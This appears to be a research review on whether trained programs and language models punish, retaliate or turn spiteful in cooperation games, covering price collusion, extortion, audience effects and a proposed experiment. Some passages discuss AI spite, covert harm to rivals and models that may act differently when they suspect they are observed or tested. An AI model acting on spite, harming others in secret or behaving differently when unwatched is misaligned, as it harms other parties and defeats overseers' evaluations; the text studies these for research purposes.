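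These programs could not represent why somebody had punished them, at least not from their inputs, which didn't include the punishment. A program that lost points after defecting would learn to defect less without any information about who had taken the points or why. Third parties, however, could see what both players had just done before deciding whether to punish. In *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI models, a newcomer can see a red mark on anyone who has just been punished, but has to work out the norm for itself.

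In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained programs with a longer memory, which could use the entire history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half the time they faced another learner, and half the time a randomly generated fixed strategy. They weren't told which type of opponent they had, so they learned to identify it during the game and adapt.

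Their ability to adapt made the programs vulnerable to extortion, in which one player responds to the other's moves so that the other does best by cooperating on unfair terms. The researchers stopped training one of the adaptable programs and trained a new one against it, and the new program learned to take the larger share. When two extortionate programs then trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. Programs ended up defecting on each other if they knew from the start what kind of opponent they faced, or if they had trained only against other learners.

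This result is the closest of these to special deterrence, since the programs gained by changing how a particular partner behaved. But the game had only two players, so it can't show whether an audience matters, and defecting on a partner is an ambiguous punishment.

### A training habit in a one-time encounter

A pricing program trained against the same rival for a million periods could later face a different firm for a single sale. If that firm undercuts it, the program may still cut its own price, because its inputs are past prices, which don't show whether there will be another period. This is the training analogue of the mismatch hypothesis, since a response that was useful in repeated training encounters persists where it no longer helps.

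The habit should persist only if the program has stopped learning and either can't recognise the new situation or never learned to treat it differently. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, extra profits dropped from 85 to about 20 percent of the gap. The programs kept trying prices that had worked well with their old partners, but they went on learning, and much of the lost profit returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. In tests without further learning, *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that collusion disappeared outside the training environment, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured an 80 percent fall in how far prices exceeded the competitive level. These experiments show that old habits can fail with a new partner, but they don't test a one-time encounter, because the new pairs also met repeatedly.

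Researchers could test for mismatch by training one set of programs in long relationships and another in single encounters, then having both face a single offence, with and without a clear signal that there will be no second meeting. This test would be easy to run and wouldn't depend on guesses about ancestral life. More retaliation by the first set would be good evidence of mismatch, especially if it continued despite the signal. If the programs had instead trained on a mixture of long and short relationships with unreliable signals, some retaliation in one-time encounters could be a sensible bet, as in the error-management simulations.

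A language model could also retaliate against strangers because it has copied the habit from people, however people came to have it. It could do this even if it had never gained anything from a repeated encounter.

### When punishing becomes a goal

A program that retaliates only because retaliation benefits it could, with further training, come to value the harm itself. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They count vengefulness as spite directed at those who seem to have done wrong, and distinguish it from punishing as a means to something else. They worry that spite would make conflicts between AI systems more destructive, because a spiteful system has less reason to avoid a conflict that damages both sides.

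They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Others may give way to a system that seems willing to suffer losses in a conflict, much as Frank argued about anger.
- Harming others may directly improve a system's score, for example if developers keep only the agent that does best relative to its rivals.
- A system may imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
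- A tendency that training did favour may generalise badly to new situations.

The second possibility is the exception in the table above. A program that benefits whenever its rivals do worse can gain by harming them in secret, even if they have done nothing to it.

Macé and colleagues also explain how excessive punishment could survive training. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Neither defects, so neither ever carries out the punishment, and training has no chance to correct its severity. The pricing experiments suggest this is a realistic concern. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the programs rarely encountered prices other than their usual ones late in training, so their responses to other prices were largely untrained. But those responses were erratic rather than especially harsh.

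Some remedies look easy to apply. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results rather than on how they compare with others, and filtering vengeful examples out of the data a system learns to imitate. But developers may want a system to punish sometimes, since one that never does is easy to exploit, and nobody yet has a good test for telling useful punishment from spite. Macé and colleagues are also unsure whether these measures would have a lasting effect on a system that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend.

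Evolutionary arguments may not carry over to AI systems. An angry temperament protects its owner only if others can recognise it and adjust, and many training set-ups don't allow this. Partners may change from game to game with no way to identify them, or follow fixed strategies that punishment can't alter. Natural selection can also reward harming competitors, because it favours whoever leaves more descendants than they do. A program that learns from its own score gains from a rival's loss only if the game is set up that way, and a model that learns to predict text isn't rewarded for deterring anyone. Macé and colleagues add that evolutionary pressures don't predict how a tendency will generalise, citing religious doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal torment.

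Today's language models are usually trained first on text and then with reward, so their behaviour alone may not show which kind of training produced a punitive habit. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that language-model agents punished less in private, which either kind of training could produce. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports punishment that wasn't retaliatory at all. Comparing the same model before and after reward training would help to identify the source. If the model already punished more in front of an audience before reward training, it probably learned this from human writing.

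## Whether language models punish in response to the same cues

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tests Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in public goods games. Versions further trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than versions trained only to continue text. The study compares games with and without punishment only for the further-trained versions, so it can't show which stage of training a tendency to punish comes from. It does show whom the models punish, which matters because punishment can't deter free-riders if it mostly falls on other players.

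### Paying to punish

In each of ten rounds, four copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute. After seeing the contributions, each copy could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more were punished more, and only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. This pattern varied considerably with model size and wording, so the study presents it as provisional.

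The punishment a model received hardly predicted how much it imposed in the next round (the correlations ran from −0.13 to 0.12). The study presents this as evidence that the models don't retaliate, but the experiment gave them little chance to. The prompt for the punishment decision, as printed in the appendix, lists only that round's contributions and leaves out earlier punishment, which a model would need to be told about in order to retaliate.

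The study also changed the sanction's name while keeping its effect the same. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used the phrase assigning "points". Contributions were also higher with "punishment" at two of the other three model sizes tested, but slightly lower with the 7-billion-parameter model (12.6 against 13.1). These figures are for contributions, so they don't show whether a model punishes more readily under one name than another.

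Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a choice between rewarding and punishing. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy joined either a group with sanctions or a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member 1 token or to take away 3. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The table compares two ordinary models and two reasoning models with people in the earlier experiment that this one was based on.

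| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward | Players contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Close to none by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, high setting (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, and the researchers wonder whether models understand deterrence at all. But the ordinary models had no free-riders to punish. The two reasoning models had many, and they punished more, relative to how much they rewarded, than the ordinary models did. This is consistent with either deterrence or retribution. The researchers shuffled the players' labels every round, so a model couldn't recognise a repeat offender or gain a reputation for punishing.

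Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models to decide whether to punish a single offence, 100 times each. The model could give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender. It was either a victim that had given its partner 50 points and received nothing, or a bystander that had seen one player take points from another.

| | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
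|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o's pattern is the reverse of what Pedersen and his co-workers found with insults, where victims punished and bystanders mostly didn't. This would be surprising if the model simply copied people. However, when GPT-4o was the victim, its partner had only failed to be generous, while as a bystander it saw a theft in which the victim lost more than the thief gained. The difference may therefore come from the offences rather than the roles.

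Deterrence should also depend on how much the punisher gives up. *Outraged AI* (2025) varied the number of points, from 0 to 9, that models had to give up to punish an unfair division of 30 points. It concludes that emotion influences models more than the loss of points does when they enforce fairness.

### Being watched and reacting to a reputation

Many experiments with "reputation" in the title test only whether a model responds to another's reputation, for example by refusing to cooperate with a known cheat. They don't test for an audience effect, which is a change in how the model punishes when others will learn what it has done.

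*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* tested for an audience effect. Its agents were copies of GPT-4o, each given an invented background and personality and prompted to think about what the other player was like. An agent saw somebody keep all of $10 he could have shared, and could pay $2 to take $6 from him. The share of agents that punished was 64.8 percent when their next partner would know their decision and 48.9 percent when it would stay private. The gap was somewhat larger among the students in Kurzban's second experiment.

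The agents' audience could entrust them with money but could not cheat them, so appearing trustworthy explains the difference better than deterrence does. Partners entrusted punishers with an average of 50 percent of their money, compared with 41 percent for non-punishers. The audience effect may also depend on the characters that the researchers wrote. Without those characters, GPT-4o punished every time, so an audience could not increase punishment. A model playing a person may well play someone who cares about being watched, which tells us little about how the model behaves when it isn't playing anyone.

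*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' cooperation depended heavily on their partner's reputation. Before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the researchers told each model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about him. Across Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the models cooperated in 62 percent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 42 percent with those described as competitive. Nobody was watching the models, and when the game began, a partner with a bad reputation hadn't yet done anything to them.

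*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of reputation. Six models met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent moves, while their own moves were recorded for later partners to see. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs were 0.32, compared with 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when the same players kept meeting. The study didn't test models that could see a partner's record while their own moves stayed hidden, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from being watched.

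A longer record, which also covered the past partners' own histories, lowered the payoff to 0.23. The longer record should have helped punishers, because it lets others see that a punisher defected against a cheat and not an innocent partner. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is hard to describe as punishment.

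Whether a model benefits from punishing in front of other models depends on how they judge the punishment. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether a person who had helped or refused to help somebody was good or bad. Nearly all disapproved of refusing to help a good person. They disagreed about refusing to help a bad person, though newer versions within a family tended to approve of it. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to a norm under which refusing to help bad people is good and helping them is bad. Punishing a bad person by refusing to help could therefore improve a model's standing with some models and damage it with others.

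### The length of the relationship

Most evidence on repeated encounters comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where a model can retaliate only by defecting. The first results conflicted. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 especially forgiving when opponents defected less than 30 percent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, one of the models studied in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), defected for good after the other player defected once, even when that player went back to cooperating. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, describes models that respond quickly to defection but are also generous.

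*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which the chance of another round barely affected how much language models cooperated, although it is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. Q-learning programs do respond to it, as people do. The difference between language models and people counts against the idea that language models just reproduce what people do in experiments. However, this evidence concerns cooperation, and people seem much less sensitive to future contact when they punish.

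Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. After cooperating with a partner who defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always defected, and Llama 3.3 defected 37 times. GPT-5 mixed two strategies, both of which respond to exploitation by defecting.

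The researchers then varied the chance of another round from 99 to 50 percent. When the game was likely to be shorter, Gemini cooperated less at the start and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection. Claude and Llama behaved the same whatever the probability. However, Llama forgave about a quarter of defections when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", and none when the prompt gave any probability of ending.

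We shouldn't conclude that the models can't calculate, because a good strategist could have cooperated in all three of the cases that Tewolde and colleagues compared, where the chance of another round, *w*, was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In their game, two players each earn 2 a round by cooperating. Suppose that cheating brings 3 once and that the victim then defects forever, leaving the cheat with 1 a round. Cooperating is then worth 2/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which are equal when *w* is 0.5. The break-even point for Pal's payoffs is also 0.5, the lowest value tested in that study.

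A more basic difficulty is that defecting against a defector brings an immediate gain. A player who expects fewer future rounds has less reason to give up points to deter defection, but more reason to defect for its own gain. A model that defects more in short games might therefore punish less in them if punishing meant losing points.

Final rounds have the same problem, though they show that models differ. When Pal and colleagues announced exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. De Melo and colleagues report that in the last round against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. The largest Qwen model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, yet it almost never cut its contribution in a round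 that the prompt announced as the last. It seems to have responded to the kind of game rather than to how many rounds were left. In some games the Qwen models could also pay to punish in the final round, but the study doesn't report that punishment separately.

### Apologies, regret and explanations

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model will pay more to punish an offender who will understand why they are being punished. The closest studies test how models react to what the offender does or shows.

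*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put copies of fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models into small societies that shared out points. After one member betrayed another, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or restitution. If the models' responses depended on whether the offender understood, the apology should have had more effect. But the reprimand may have worked better because an apology is easy to fake, or because a reprimand shows that the group won't tolerate another betrayal. The study's own explanation is that its agents conform to the behaviour they observe in their group.

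In de Melo's experiments, some partners showed regret on their faces after exploiting the model, while others showed joy. An earlier set of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated in about 55 percent of rounds with the regretful partners and 44 percent with the joyful ones. In the newer models, the face had no reliable effect overall. The two kinds of partner also showed different faces after both players had cooperated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regret over the exploitation. Nor can a face show whether the partner regrets what he did or only fears the consequences.

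One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for its choices reads like a standard account of deterrence. Its partner had exploited it and then looked regretful. Claude found the expression encouraging but wrote, "I must follow through with my punishment response", because the partner might otherwise expect to defect without consequences.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a design closer to what we need. One model acts as a manager and can punish the others. In the first condition, everyone sees the punishment and the manager's reason. In the second, only the punished player knows about it. In the third, that player sees a loss without learning who caused it or why. The third condition isn't hidden punishment in Crockett's sense, because the player notices the loss and only the manager can punish. The manager also has an official role, so its decisions may resemble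 a court's more than a victim's.

### Other explanations for the results

Language models were probably trained on descriptions of many of these experiments. The trust game with GPT-4o agents follows a design that Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, so the agents may have reproduced a known result. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training text. Pal and colleagues made the game harder to recognise by calling the two moves L and R and avoiding the usual vocabulary, but they kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that researchers have used for decades, and a model could recognise the game from those numbers alone.

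Wording can affect a model's choices as much as the factors researchers mean to study. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games with five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20. They multiplied every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic situation unchanged. Cooperation still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and it also varied with the language of the prompt. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt told them to be selfish than if it told them to be cooperative. The models' next moves also generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so a run of defections may not be retaliation.

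An instruction can have a large effect too. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini began defecting almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues gave every model that goal, so the near-universal defection in their one-off games may partly reflect the instruction. Models also differ widely from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the most cooperative of 25 models cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative.

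Models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence of what caused those choices. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o correctly identify the best move and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". Asking a model for its reasons can also change its choice. De Melo and colleagues therefore collected the older models' explanations in separate runs, but they asked the newer models to explain every move. This difference may partly explain why facial expressions affected the newer models less.

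A model may also suspect that it is being tested, since Li and Shirado's prompts begin by saying that it is taking part in a study. If it assumes that its developers read everything it writes, telling it "nobody will know" can't remove the audience. A model that would take secret revenge if it felt unobserved might then look merciful in every condition. This could hide an audience effect, but it is a poor explanation for one that does appear. Being watched by researchers should also matter less to a model that punishes only to deter, because they are not going to steal its points.

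### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would give models a punishment that costs them something and brings no immediate benefit. Suppose that a partner takes 10 points from the model, which can then pay 3 points to take 9 from the partner. The partner has nothing to offer and can only steal again, so the model has no valuable relationship to protect. The experiment would vary three things independently:

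- **Audience.** Nobody else learns what the model did, or five observers learn of it who will never deal with the model, or five observers learn of it who will each get a chance to steal from it.
- **Continuation probability.** The chance of another meeting with the partner is 0.2 or 0.8.
- **Acknowledgment.** The partner learns of the loss and the reason for it, and has to confirm that he has understood before play continues, or the punishment is hidden and he never learns that he lost anything.

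This makes twelve conditions. Every prompt would state how well punishment works, using figures from earlier rounds so that the statements are true. If a partner who understands becomes 30 percentage points less likely to steal at each later meeting, and each possible thief does 1 point less harm, the earlier inequality gives the following returns.

| Who learns of the punishment | Another meeting unlikely (0.2) | Another meeting likely (0.8) |
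|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless observers only | 0 | 0 |
| Possible thieves only | 5 | 5 |
| The partner only | 0.75 | 12 |
| The partner and harmless observers | 0.75 | 12 |
| The partner and possible thieves | 5.75 | 17 |

A model that punishes strategically should spend 3 points on punishment only when it would gain more than that. It should ignore harmless observers, and respond to the chance of another meeting only when the partner will understand. It should also change its choices when punishing takes 6 points, because punishing in front of possible thieves is then no longer worthwhile unless the partner understands and is likely to come back. There would be no reason to expect this change from a model that had only learned to punish more when watched.

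If a model imitates people, it should punish more in front of any observers, harmless or not, and should sometimes punish even when nobody will ever know. The chance of meeting the offender again should matter little, and the model should prefer that the offender understand why they were punished even when another meeting is unlikely. These predictions come from human experiments with other designs, so the researchers would also have to run this experiment with people and compare their results with the model's in each condition.

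The evidence would favour neither explanation if the model punished equally in all twelve conditions, or if its choices depended more on the wording than on the conditions. In some games a computer should cause the loss, as in Crockett's experiment, because a model that takes just as many points from a partner who did nothing wrong isn't retaliating. We would also learn little from a model that never punishes, since it may be calibrated to a different price or have learned in training to avoid harming anyone.

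Testing the effect of acknowledgment requires a second stage, because the partner can show that he understands the punishment only after he receives it. He would reply in one of three ways: that he was wrong and won't do it again, that he sees nothing wrong with what he did but won't risk it again, or that he understands and will carry on. The model could then pay to punish him once more. If it punishes to deter, it should stop after either of the first two replies, provided it treats them as sincere. If it punishes to make the partner accept blame, it should stop only after the first.

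The prompts should describe an unfamiliar setting, perhaps agents sharing computing time, and avoid the word "punishment". Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes roughly 400 choices per condition. These should be spread across many wordings and several payoff scales, because 400 answers to a single prompt would show only how the model responds to that prompt. The researchers should ask separate copies of the model whether they recognise the experiment or suspect a test, so that the question can't influence the choices. If the audience effect is larger in versions of the task that arouse less suspicion, suspicion probably reduced the measured effect in the others.

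Even if the model's behavior matched the strategic pattern exactly, that wouldn't show that reward had taught it to deter. A capable model has been trained on plenty of game theory and could work out the inequality from the prompt. The researchers could compare the model before and after reward training. They could also leave out the figures on how well punishment works, so that the model had to rely on whatever it had learned about when punishing is worthwhile.
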